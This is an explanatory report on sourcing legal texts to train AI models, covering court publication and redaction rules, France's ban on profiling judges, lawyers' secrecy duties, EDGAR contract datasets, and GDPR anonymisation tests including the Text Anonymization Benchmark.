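American courts name the parties, the witnesses and the judge. Federal rules require only limited redaction. The lawyers who file documents are responsible for it, and the court's clerk does not check their work. In a civil case, the lawyer must shorten social security, taxpayer and financial account numbers to their last four digits, reduce birth dates to the year, and replace children's names with initials. Marant's name, year of birth, depression and workplace would all stay in the judgment.

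The rules are a little stricter for social security and immigration cases, whose files are full of medical and family details. The public can generally read those files only at the courthouse, but the judge's opinion is available online.

A court can also seal a document or a whole case, for example to protect a trade secret or a child, and researchers then cannot get the sealed files even if they pay. Judges must usually have a good reason to seal court records, because the public has a long-established right of access to them.

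The federal courts' online system, PACER, has long charged 10 cents a page, with a limit of $3 for most documents. Opinions are free, but 100,000 lawyers' filings of 20 pages each would cost $200,000. Researchers can ask for an exemption.

Downloading decisions from free collections outside the court system is often more practical than getting them from the courts. Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project has scanned more than 6 million state and federal decisions from printed law reports and offers them for download. No reliable figure exists for the share of all American decisions available, partly because many state trial courts decide cases without a written opinion.

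### How much data protection law explains

France, Germany and the Netherlands are all subject to the GDPR, but the share of court decisions they publish ranges from under 1% to nearly all. The GDPR leaves the choice to national law, since Article 86 lets public bodies disclose official documents under rules that reconcile public access with data protection.

Tradition explains more of the difference. Courts and legal publishers long saw publication as a way to develop the law, and a decision in another routine rent dispute does little to develop it. France abandoned this approach in 2016 because its legislators wanted transparency and material for new businesses.

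The law has had more effect on whether decisions include names, though again the GDPR is not the main cause. France's data protection authority recommended in 2001 that free databases leave out the names of parties and witnesses, 17 years before the GDPR applied. British courts kept naming parties while the GDPR applied directly in the UK, and Irish courts still generally name them.

Removing names also makes publication expensive. If checking each decision took ten minutes, France's expected 2 million decisions a year would require about 333,000 hours of work, or roughly 200 full-time employees. French courts can publish on this scale because software removes the names and people reread only selected decisions. A German court that does the work by hand has a good reason to publish less. Privacy rules therefore probably reduce the number of published judgments indirectly, through this expense,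 and the effect probably shrinks as the software improves.

Some of the newest proposals cover information other than personal data. Ludet's working group wants courts to remove company names too, because business groups fear that foreign competitors could use AI to piece together a company's weaknesses from commercial judgments.

### The French ban on profiling judges

Judges' names remain in French judgments, but since March 2019 Article L.111-13 has banned anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. Zambrano gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

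The laboratory may therefore train a model on judgments that name the judge, but it may not build a tool that predicts how often Judge Halloran will side with employers. The word "effect" creates a further risk, because a general model might learn to associate a judge's name with certain outcomes and predict that judge's rulings for a user, even if its developer never intended it to.

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano tried to find out under this ban whether the outcome of a custody dispute depends on which judge decides it. The study used 10,306 cases from the French appeal courts, obtained through a university subscription. Courts can rule separately on each child, so these cases contained 18,937 rulings.

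To avoid connecting a real name with a result, Zambrano handled the two separately:

1. The researcher split each judgment, so that the part naming the judge was separate from the part giving the outcome.
2. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, extracted the judges' names, and a program replaced each with a seven-letter French word, such as "Anatole" or "Gargote".
3. The language model extracted the outcome from the other part.
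4. The researcher joined outcome and code word through the name of the file.

Thirteen presiding judges had each issued more than 300 rulings. Zambrano trained a specialist model on each of these judges' rulings, and a general model on the 11,975 rulings by other judges. The models predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both, based on facts such as what each parent had asked for, what the child preferred and who lived near the school.

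All 13 specialist models beat the general model on their own judge's remaining rulings with one statistical method, and nine of the 13 did with each of two other methods. Specialist models usually did worse on other judges' rulings. Zambrano concludes that a judge's identity measurably affects the outcome.

The evidence supports this, but less strongly than the scores suggest. One judge's test set had only 63 rulings. Siblings usually share the same facts and outcome, so unless Zambrano kept their rulings together when setting some aside for testing, a specialist model could have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's. The general model had no such advantage on that judge's cases. The judges also sat in different cities, where families and housing differ.

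Because of the ban, Zambrano could not publish the real names beside the results. A parent cannot look up the judge in their own case, and other researchers cannot test whether a judge's age or career explains the pattern. But Zambrano reports that "Anatole" sat in Nancy and decided 457 of the cases between 2007 and 2015. Anyone with access to the same judgments could probably identify the judge. It would be easier still if Zambrano released all the data, as promised in the paper, and included case numbers.

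The study may also have come closer to violating the ban than its method implies. It sorted rulings by judge's name, then compared and predicted the judges' decisions. Zambrano treats the code words as sufficient protection, but a court could decide that the law forbids the comparison itself.

### Open justice against privacy

One argument for keeping names in published court decisions is that they help the public check the courts. A report by France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale, quotes the European Court of Human Rights as saying that publicity guards against secret justice beyond public scrutiny. When decisions include names, a journalist can find out whether a judge had a conflict of interest or whether a landlord has lost 40 similar cases.

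Judges' names can also reveal unequal treatment. Zambrano describes research on asylum decisions in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that minors and LGBTQ claimants did much better before judges who granted asylum often. The researchers had picked six judges with extreme records, so their comparison was bound to show a large gap. Still, they could not have made the comparison without knowing which judge decided each case.

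Defenders of privacy reply that a public hearing exposes people far less than a permanent database does. A few strangers might have sat in the courtroom when Marant's psychiatrist gave evidence, but any future employer could search for Marant's name online. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Gray and van Eechoud (2015), in *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles*, warn that such exposure can discourage people from dealing with public bodies at all. Someone with Marant's illness might decide not to sue. They also argue that unrestricted reuse of personal data conflicts with the principle of collecting data for a specified purpose. They propose deciding separately who may read the data and what readers may do with them.

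Supporters of open justice can answer that courts already grant anonymity in cases that need it. But a litigant has to know to ask for it before publication, and search engines and other databases may copy a judgment within days.

For judges, the privacy argument is about safety and independence. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a French judges' union, says that publishing judges' names puts insidious pressure on them at a time of threats against the courts, and lets companies build statistical models of their decisions. Ludet's group agreed almost unanimously that courts should remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers. It proposed letting researchers and legal publishers get fuller versions of the decisions under a paid agreement with the Cour de cassation.

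The government then included the removal of judges' and clerks' names in Article 10 of a criminal justice bill. In June 2026 the Assemblée nationale adopted amendments to delete the article. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, relied on the public interest in open court data, and Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that judgments without these names would be harder to understand and analyse. Another proposal for deletion, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 387*, pointed out that judges rule in the name of the French people. Some deputies instead proposed an amendment extending the article to company names, on the ground that the original safeguards no longer suffice. A joint committee of both chambers met on 8 July to settle the text (Sénat, 2026). Anyone starting a collection of French decisions should check the current wording of Article L.111-13.

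The open-justice argument for publishing names is much stronger for judges than for litigants. Judges exercise public power, and the public has a reason to know who they are. A reader can usually follow a ruling on sick leave without knowing who was ill. The existing French rule roughly reflects this difference and places little burden on AI developers.

### Why the court's permission is not enough

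Courts that publish judgments are required by law to do so. A laboratory or company that builds a training dataset from those judgments has no such duty, so it needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. It also needs an exception that allows it to process the details of illnesses and convictions that remain in the text.

The Cour de cassation's *Conditions générales d'utilisation* (2022), the terms for reusing Judilibre, allow commercial reuse but warn that the judgments may still contain personal data. They treat each reuser as the controller of its own processing. Reusers must name the source, observe the ban on profiling, and keep their copies current. The court recommends updating the copies at least every 72 hours, which is practical only for a stored dataset.

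One condition of reuse is that a reuser may not change the court's redactions on its own initiative, whether to restore details or to remove more. The only exception is a party's or third party's name that the court missed, which the reuser must hide provisionally and report. This condition suits AI work badly, because the GDPR's rule on data minimisation may require the laboratory to delete identifying details such as "the only pharmacist at Torvik hospital", and removing judges' names would be the easiest way to avoid profiling them.

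The laboratory could keep an unaltered copy for reference and make a separate training version with more details removed. It could argue that the condition protects the published judgment, and that a contract term cannot override the GDPR. But the terms do not clearly allow such a version, so the laboratory should ask the Cour de cassation before starting.

### Where the 100,000 judgments could come from

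Judilibre alone has five times as many civil appeal judgments as the project needs, and the European e-Justice Portal confirms that software can download them in bulk. A model trained only on these would know only French law, so the laboratory might prefer a mixture like this one:

| Source | Judgments | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| French appeal courts | 50,000 | Health details and other sensitive facts remain |
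| Dutch courts | 20,000 | The lower courts' selection favours serious and newsworthy cases |
| German federal courts | 10,000 | These courts mostly review points of law, so the judgments contain little about evidence |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | 10,000 | The decisions are in German, French or Italian |
| European Court of Human Rights | 10,000 | Most applicants' names remain, often beside convictions or political views |

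The laboratory could add British judgments if the National Archives granted it a licence for computational analysis. It could not obtain many ordinary German first-instance judgments, unpublished oral decisions from Britain, or French family cases decided in private.

The Californian company could take all 100,000 judgments from Harvard's American collection, but it would probably have to replace the names to satisfy the GDPR. For the 30,000 employment judgments in its European plan, the French appeal courts are the best source of text without the parties' names, although some people would still be identifiable.

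## Obtaining contracts and client files

Most legal work leaves no public record. Lawyers give advice, negotiate contracts and settle disputes, and only a dispute that reaches a judge can end in a published judgment. Client files are confidential from the day a lawyer opens them, and contracts are usually private unless a law requires someone to publish them. The laboratory and the company can therefore find 100,000 judgments far more easily than 5,000 client files.

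Suppose Ilse Marant's lawyer, A. Weiss, still has the file on her dismissal. It contains her psychiatrist's full report, her payslips, emails from colleagues, a settlement offer from the hospital and Weiss's notes on the weak points of the case. The Californian company asks Weiss's firm for this file and hundreds like it.

### Who decides about a client file

For most client files, the law firm is the controller. In an example from the EDPB, a company hires a firm to represent it in a dispute. The company gives no instructions about personal data, and the firm largely decides which information to use and how.

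For some work a firm may be only a processor. The National Law Review describes a client that hires a firm just to review or host documents, and that approves the software and the storage itself. Such a firm cannot offer the documents to an AI developer, because the decision belongs to the client. The same is true of a software vendor that stores files for law firms. If it trained its own model on them without instructions, it would become the controller of that training and need its own ground. (California's limits on service providers have a similar effect.)

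### Whether training is compatible with the client's purpose

Marant gave Weiss her medical report to win a dismissal case. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a controller that wants to use data for another purpose must compare the two purposes, unless the person consents or a law authorises the new use. The article lists five factors:

| Factor | Training the company's model on Marant's file |
|---|---|
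| Link between the purposes | Weak, because winning the case has nothing to do with building software |
| Context of collection | Marant spoke to a lawyer in confidence and had no contact with the company |
| Nature of the data | Health data and a colleague's conviction |
| Possible consequences | A future employer could learn of the illness if the model reproduced it |
| Safeguards | Potentially strong, if the firm replaces identifying details before the training |

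Of the five factors, only the safeguards favour the company. The GDPR gives the factors no fixed weights, but a controller would struggle to argue that safeguards alone outweigh the other four.

In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database after a technical fault. The Court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes of collecting the data and reusing it, and found one between providing the service those customers had paid for and correcting errors. By this reasoning, a law firm has a better case for using closed files to fix its own document search than for supplying them to an AI developer.

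The firm could instead anonymise the files and hand over only the anonymised versions. Europe's data protection authorities accepted in 2014 that anonymising data can be compatible with the original purpose, provided that the result really is anonymous. That condition is hard to meet for a file as detailed as Marant's.

The laboratory does not have to pass the compatibility test because the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected. It must still account for the other people whose data is in the file and for the lawyer's duty of secrecy.

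### The people who never hired the lawyer

Marant's consent would not cover data about the colleague with the theft conviction or the hospital manager who dismissed her. The manager, having just lost the case, would have little reason to let Marant's lawyer use that data to train a model.

Suppose each file names eight people, and each would independently agree with a probability of 80%. The probability that all eight agree is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so only about 840 of the 5,000 files would be usable in full. From the rest, the firm would have to delete what it holds about those who refused, which in a dispute may be half of the information in the file.

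Without consent, the company would have to rely on legitimate interest, and these people's expectations would weigh heavily against that claim. Article 14 of the GDPR also requires a controller to notify people when it obtains their data from someone else, but makes an exception if a legal duty of professional secrecy requires the data to stay confidential. Weiss can therefore keep information about the manager without telling the manager. A company that obtained the file for training could hardly rely on the same exception, since the file would no longer be secret.

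Courts also restrict how some documents may be used. In Ireland, a party that receives documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, may generally use them only for that case unless the court permits otherwise. American judges often impose similar limits through protective orders.

### Professional secrecy, privilege and confidentiality clauses

Professional secrecy is a lawyer's duty not to reveal what they learn about a client's affairs. Privilege stops a court or an opponent from demanding communications between lawyer and client. Both cover far more than personal data. If a company's plan to close a factory contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to it, but the company's lawyer must still keep it secret.

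The model code of the CCBE, which represents Europe's bars and law societies, extends confidentiality to all information a lawyer learns through professional work, including from people other than the client, and to the documents the lawyer writes. Californian lawyers must preserve their clients' secrets "at their own peril", in the words of the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). In France, breaking professional secrecy is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

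In many countries, the client can release the lawyer from the duty of confidentiality. French bar rules treat this duty as absolute, so a French lawyer may be unable to hand over a file even if the client agrees. The client could still share their own copies of the documents with researchers.

A client who consents to showing privileged documents to an outsider may lose the privilege. If Marant let the company read Weiss's notes, the hospital could ask for them in a later dispute. California law protects disclosures that are reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the client consulted the lawyer, but training someone else's model is not such a purpose. A well-advised client with an open dispute would probably refuse.

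Contracts between businesses are less sensitive, but many contain a clause that forbids either party from disclosing the terms. For 20,000 contracts with two parties each, the company might need up to 40,000 permissions. Anonymising the people in the contracts would not remove this need, because the clause protects prices, deadlines and discounts. A supplier that gives one customer a 15% discount does not want its other customers to find out.

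### What bars and lawmakers say about AI tools

Most current guidance concerns lawyers who type client information into AI tools, but it also affects training, because some vendors train on what users enter.

The CCBE's October 2025 guide advises lawyers to keep all client data out of generative AI unless they have safeguards, such as a vendor's contractual promise of confidentiality, immediate deletion, or a system under the firm's own control. The Law Society of Ireland considers consumer versions of these tools, free or paid, unsuitable for client data by default. In Germany, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Artificial intelligence*, entering information in a generative AI tool would most likely count as giving it to a third party, which ends the privilege. Baker McKenzie advises French lawyers to avoid external platforms for client work in most practical cases.

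The rules on training are stricter. The International Association of Lawyers requires a client's consent if a vendor will train on the client's data, as Baker McKenzie reports in its account of Luxembourg. As quoted in The Bar Examiner, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 similarly requires informed consent before a lawyer enters client information into a "self-learning" tool, whose output could reveal it to others. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. A firm therefore cannot easily turn its archive into training data through its engagement letters.

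California's Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 January 2027. It forbids lawyers from entering confidential, identifying or other non-public information into a generative AI system unless access is restricted to the lawyer and to authorised people who must keep it confidential. This is narrower than the summary in Carolino (2026), *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, which says the bill tells lawyers to keep confidential information out of generative AI. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s SB 574* describes an earlier version that covered only "public" systems. The enacted test depends on who can reach the information, so a paid tool could fail it if the vendor's model might repeat one client's facts to another user.

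The statute covers lawyers who use AI in their practice. A firm that sold its archive to a developer would probably fall outside this provision, but would violate the older duty to keep clients' secrets. Farella Braun + Martel point out that even where the law permits a private tool, some corporate clients forbid it in their guidelines for outside lawyers.

None of this prevents a firm from training a model for itself. The CCBE's *technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026) calls a model on the lawyer's own premises the most secure option for confidentiality. It also mentions that firms can fine-tune models on their internal material when they run them on rented servers. Equipment to run the most capable models as fast as commercial providers would have cost about €6 million in 2025, plus €50,000 a month for electricity, but smaller models need much less. The firm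 must still comply with the GDPR and avoid using a former client's secrets against them. In the CCBE's example, a firm represents A against B, a former client whose file is still in the firm's AI system.

The laboratory's best chance of using client files may be to send its training program to a firm, which would run it on its own computers and return only test scores. The trained model would also have to stay at the firm, since it might have memorised parts of the files. This could produce good research, but nobody else could inspect the data or repeat the experiment.

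### The contracts that companies must publish

American securities law makes large numbers of contracts public. Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must file their "material contracts", meaning important agreements outside the ordinary course of business, in EDGAR, a free public database.

Adelson and Nyarko (2025) describe the largest collection in *The Material Contracts Corpus*. They went through all 3.5 million filings from January 2000 to March 2023 and found 1,038,766 contracts at separate web addresses, though some have the same text. They labelled 1,993 contracts by hand, trained a small language model on the labels, and used it to sort the rest into broad types. In tests on contracts not used in training, the model was right 95% of the time.

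The project's 20,000 contracts would be only about 2% of this corpus. A random sample of that size would contain about 7,800 employment agreements, 5,800 financing agreements and 600 leases. Most of the employment agreements would concern executives and directors, or set out pension and bonus plans. The SEC's rules make most companies publish most of their executives' employment agreements, as *OpenEDGAR* (2018) explains, but not those of ordinary employees such as cleaners or nurses. Half of the documents come from companies incorporated in Delaware, and nearly 30% are amendments, which may contain only the changed clauses. Companies may black out some commercially sensitive terms, so prices are often missing.

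Other researchers have made smaller, more specialised datasets from EDGAR. *LAW* (2024) uses 17,831 investment fund contracts. *Kleister* (2020) used Google to find non-disclosure agreements on EDGAR, which has no simple way to list them. Of the 500 agreements collected, 117 were duplicates. These agreements are public only because companies attached them to mandatory filings.

The best-known dataset is the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (*CUAD*), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) built from 510 EDGAR contracts of 25 types. Law students marked 13,101 clauses in 41 categories that lawyers look for, such as the governing law or a ban on transferring the contract. Each student first trained for 70 to 100 hours, and three more people checked every mark.

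Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that EDGAR contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. This helps training because rare clauses appear often enough for a model to learn them. It is a serious weakness in a tool for tenants or small shops, whose contracts are usually short standard forms that nobody negotiated. Researchers still keep using EDGAR contracts. *ContractEval* (2025) tested newer language models on CUAD's 102 test contracts. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a collection of legal tests limited to public datasets, took its contract data from EDGAR and from 50 websites' terms of service.

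A laboratory in the EU would also want contracts under European law. Slovakia has published most of its public bodies' contracts online since 2011, and the Czech Republic has a similar register. Both countries are subject to the GDPR. These contracts are biased towards what governments buy.

### How much of the shortage does data protection cause?

The following table gives estimates of what would happen if each obstacle were removed while all the others stayed in place. "Yes" means that a large public dataset would probably exist. Removing non-publication means requiring publication by law, and "secrecy" includes confidentiality clauses.

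| Documents | Data protection | Secrecy | Copyright | Non-publication | Access fees | Annotation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German local court judgments | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| American lawyers' court filings | No | No | No | No, already public | Yes | No |
| Private business contracts | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Home leases, ordinary job contracts | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
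| Client files | No | US: perhaps; EU: no | No | No | No | No |
| Contracts with expert labels | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A duty to publish affects access to judgments more than data protection does, as the contrast between France and Germany showed. Such a duty also made contracts available on EDGAR, since confidentiality clauses normally allow disclosures that the law requires. Fees mainly limit access to American court filings.

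Annotating contracts is expensive whatever privacy law applies. Hendrycks and colleagues valued CUAD's labels at over $2 million, assuming that people reviewed each of 9,283 pages at least four times, at 5 to 10 minutes per review and $500 an hour. That is about $4,000 per contract, or $80 million for the project's 20,000 contracts. CUAD's labels probably cost much less than the estimate, because law students do not earn a lawyer's hourly rate. Expense also limited *Contract Discovery* (2019) to 21 types of clause. Adelson and Nyarko's automatic sorting of a million contracts suggests that expense is becoming less of an obstacle, although recognising a lease is much easier than finding every clause that matters in it.

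Copyright causes a different kind of loss. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) lists several resources that disappeared after researchers had used them. Copyright complaints led to the removal of Books3, a collection of books, and MATH, a widely used mathematics test. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it after complaints about its training data. None of these was a legal dataset. Judgments are free of copyright in many countries, and few companies would sue over the wording of a supply agreement.

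Copyright does matter for what publishers add to judgments. The CCBE's 2025 guide cites a US ruling against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied material from the legal database Westlaw. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that an appeals court also ruled against Ross in September 2026. But counting withdrawn datasets would exaggerate copyright's role in the shortage, because withdrawals make the news while client files that law firms never share go unnoticed.

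The best evidence that data protection is a minor cause of the lack of public client files comes from the United States. Its privacy law is much looser than the GDPR, and many states have no general privacy statute, yet American researchers have no large public collection of client files either. American lawyers keep files secret because of professional duties that predate these privacy laws. If the EU repealed the GDPR, Weiss would still need permission to give Marant's file to the company.

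This comparison shows that lawyers' duty of secrecy is enough to keep client files private, but it doesn't show that data protection law has no effect. Where both apply, either can keep the files private without the other. If American bars allowed lawyers to share old files for research, a dataset might appear within a few years. If EU bars did the same, researchers would still have to justify using personal data about every opponent and witness.

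Clients occasionally release their lawyers from secrecy. A supermarket chain, for example, might do so for 500 closed disputes with employees because it wants a better tool for handling such disputes. Whether the project could go ahead would then depend on the employees' rights under the GDPR. In the United States, the federal energy regulator published the emails of employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, in 2003, and researchers still use a version with about half a million messages. Some came from Enron's lawyers, and many were purely private. An EU authority could hardly have released the collection in the same form.

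Data protection therefore seems to explain little of today's shortage of contracts and client files. It seems to explain somewhat more of the shortage of leases and job contracts, which contain personal details but are rarely secret. Its effect would grow if the other obstacles were removed. Reforming professional secrecy would give European researchers few new client files unless they could also remove the identities of the people in them.

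## Removing identities from legal text

Even after software deletes every name from Ilse Marant's judgment, the remaining text may still be personal data. The GDPR no longer applies if the text is anonymous, but if someone could still work out who the claimant was, the laboratory has only pseudonymised it and all its GDPR duties continue.

### One text, two legal answers

Whether a text is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each carried a random 33-digit code instead of the commenter's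 name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The European Data Protection Supervisor argued that pseudonymised data are always personal data, because somebody holds the information needed to reverse the process. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, but could be anonymous for Deloitte if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information. The courts never finally decided whether Deloitte met these conditions, because both parties withdrew the case after it returned to the lower court, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. The ruling concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, which the Court interprets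 in the same way as the GDPR.

Suppose A. Weiss's law firm replaces the names in 500 client files and sends them to the Californian company. The edited files remain personal data for the firm because it has the originals. They are anonymous for the company only if it could not recognise the clients, for instance from a published judgment about the same dispute. If the company then passes the files to someone who might recognise a client, they count as personal data for that transfer and for the recipient's use of them.

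The ruling also affects what the firm must tell its clients. A controller that collects data directly from people must tell them who will receive it, and the Court judged this duty from the controller's position at the time of collection. The firm must therefore include the company in its privacy notice even if the files will be anonymous by the time the company receives them.

### How the EDPB tests for anonymity

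The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, turn the ruling into a practical test. Public consultation ended on 30 October, and the law firm Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) predicts that the final version will keep the essence of the draft. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed writing elements of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB opposed that change.

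Under the test, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if the person they relate to is neither identified nor identifiable. A judgment about a dismissal clearly relates to the employee, so for legal text the result depends almost entirely on whether the person can be identified.

The EDPB considers a person identified when they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Those people may include neighbours, colleagues and investigative journalists. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would try to identify someone, and expects AI agents to make it easier. It treats contracts that forbid re-identification as a supplement to technical measures,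 whereas California includes such contracts, along with a public commitment, in its definition of deidentified data.

A controller can apply the test in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it asks what each person or organisation that might obtain the data could realistically do with them. This follows the legal standard exactly, but the controller may overlook someone and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the simplified approach, it asks whether anyone could identify a person using any information that exists. This is safer, though it may lead the controller to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if the simplified approach reveals a possible way to identify someone.

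Both approaches use the same three criteria.

**No Record Isolation.** The data must not contain a unique combination of details that relates to a single person. A judgment almost always does, because it describes a particular series of events at length. For example, a collection probably contains only one judgment about a hospital's only pharmacist who lost her job after eleven weeks of sick leave, so those details isolate her record even if her name is removed.

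**No Linkage.** Nobody should be able to match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. Many contracts fail this test. Deleting a managing director's name from a supply agreement achieves little if the company is still named, because anyone can look the director up in a public company register. Judgments from courts that name the parties have a similar weakness, because anyone can find the original by searching online for an unusual sentence.

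**No Inference.** Nobody should be able to infer from the data anything about one identifiable person that goes beyond general knowledge and could affect that person's rights or interests. The EDPB gives the example of a company whose six engineers earn €550,000 in total. If an internal report shows that five of them together earn €480,000, the sixth must earn €70,000.

To separate such conclusions from general knowledge, the EDPB proposes anonymising the collection twice with the same method, once with Marant's judgment and once without it, and comparing the results. If both versions support a conclusion about Marant equally well, the conclusion comes from general patterns, such as how often employees win after a dismissal during sick leave. If only the version made with her judgment supports it, that version still contains information about her.

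Data that pass all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the controller must examine whether the failure allows someone to single out a person. Most judgments will fail the first criterion, so the laboratory should expect to do this examination.

The EDPB regards a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If the laboratory keeps 99,000 anonymous judgments and 1,000 identifiable ones in one dataset, the GDPR applies to all 100,000.

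### Editing a judgment step by step

The first step is to find direct identifiers. Search patterns can find case numbers and telephone numbers. A named entity recogniser, a model that labels the names of people, places and organisations, finds most of the rest.

Quasi-identifiers come next and need more judgement, because the editor must decide what an outsider might already know. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) gave the law students who marked up their court cases a workable rule. Lasting traits, such as a date of birth, count as quasi-identifiers. Temporary circumstances count only if other people are likely to know about them, so the date of a hospital admission usually counts, but the time of a trip to the grocery store does not.

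The editor then chooses between deleting a detail, generalising it and substituting something else for it. These are possible choices for Marant's judgment:

| Detail | Treatment | Effect on the legal content |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marant | Substitute "Person 1" throughout | The reader can still follow who did what |
| Case 217/24 | Delete | None for most training |
| The only pharmacist at Torvik hospital | Generalise to "the only employee in her post" | Keeps the fact that no colleague could cover for her |
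| 14 March 2023 | Generalise to "2023" | Hides whether she sued in time |
| Eleven weeks of sick leave for depression | Generalise to "two to three months of sick leave for a mental illness" | Keeps the reason for her absence and its approximate length |
| Colleague's conviction for theft | Delete, unless the judge relied on it | May hide why the judge distrusted a witness |
| Son aged nine | Delete | None, if the ruling does not depend on him |

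Substitution has to be consistent within a document. If Marant is "Person 1" in one paragraph and "Person 4" in the next, a model will learn from a dispute that makes no sense. The software therefore has to recognise that "Ilse Marant", "Ms Marant" and "the claimant" are the same person. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes PSILENCE, a tool for international arbitration documents that links such mentions before replacing them. If a laboratory keeps a list of the replacements and the real names, the text remains personal data for it, as it did for the SRB.

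If the software misses a real name, readers cannot easily spot it when the other names have been replaced with realistic invented ones rather than labels such as "Person 1". But an invented name might belong to a real person, so the dataset should state clearly that the names are false.

After the automatic steps, a person should read at least a sample of the results and try to find the people online, as the law students did when they were unsure. The laboratory then measures how much the process missed and how much it removed unnecessarily.

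### Why finding names is not enough

A named entity recogniser would replace "Torvik" but leave "the only pharmacist at the hospital", which is enough to identify the person to any reader who knows which town the case came from.

The same method also removes too much, because it labels every organisation, place and date, including the court that decided an earlier case and the year Parliament passed a statute. These details don't identify anyone, and a legal model needs them.

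In the benchmark by Pilán and colleagues, much of what had to be hidden was not names. Of the 155,006 personal details that the students marked, only 4.4% were direct identifiers. Another 63.4% were quasi-identifiers that had to be hidden, and the rest could stay. Dates, times and durations were the largest group.

### The Text Anonymization Benchmark

The benchmark contains 1,268 English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, chosen because the court normally publishes applicants' names. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo marked the personal details in each judgment's introduction and statement of facts. They decided which details had to be removed to protect the identity of one person, usually the applicant, and flagged sensitive facts such as illnesses. They also linked different expressions for the same person or thing. Several students separately marked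 up each of 274 judgments, and pairs of students reviewed some of each other's work.

Pilán and colleagues use recall to measure privacy. Recall is the share of identifying details that a tool hides. Their version counts a detail as hidden only if the tool masks every mention of it:

recall = details masked at every mention ÷ details that the students masked

A tool that hides three of the four mentions of "Marant" would have 75% recall if each mention counted separately. Under this formula it scores zero for her name, because one visible mention is enough to identify her. The researchers calculate recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, so that good results on thousands of dates don't obscure poor results on names. When several students marked the same judgment, the calculation includes all their decisions, because there may be more than one good way to protect someone.

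Precision, the share of masked text that needed masking, shows how much useful text survives. The benchmark also has a weighted version of precision, in which a needless mask lowers the score more if the hidden word was hard to guess. The weight of a word t is −log Pr(t), where Pr(t) is the probability a language model gives to the word in its context. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a weight of 1, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a weight of about 10.

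Three of the systems scored as follows on the 127 test cases. The precision figures are unweighted.

| System | Direct identifiers hidden | Quasi-identifiers hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General named entity recogniser | 94.0% | 87.4% | 44.1% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's privacy tool, default settings | 46.0% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| Longformer, a language model trained on the benchmark's other cases | 100% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

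Presidio did badly on direct identifiers mainly because it missed every case number, and a case number directly identifies the applicant. The general recogniser masked case numbers only because it masked all long numbers, and more than half of what it masked did not need masking. The specially trained model was clearly the best, but it still left about one in twelve quasi-identifiers unmasked.

These scores probably overstate how well all three systems would work for the laboratory's project. The students protected one person per case, while the laboratory must protect Marant, her son, her psychiatrist and her former colleague. Pilán and colleagues also told the students to treat the published judgment as unknown to the public. Without that assumption the exercise would have been pointless, because anyone could have found the original by searching for a few phrases. The assumption is reasonable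 for measuring software, but a laboratory that applies the EDPB's linkage criterion cannot make it. French judgments are safer in this respect because the online version also omits the parties' names.

Even trained people disagree about what to hide. On average, the students masked 67.9% of the details they had marked, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points between students. A tool with 100% recall has therefore masked everything the students masked, but someone might still be able to identify the applicant.

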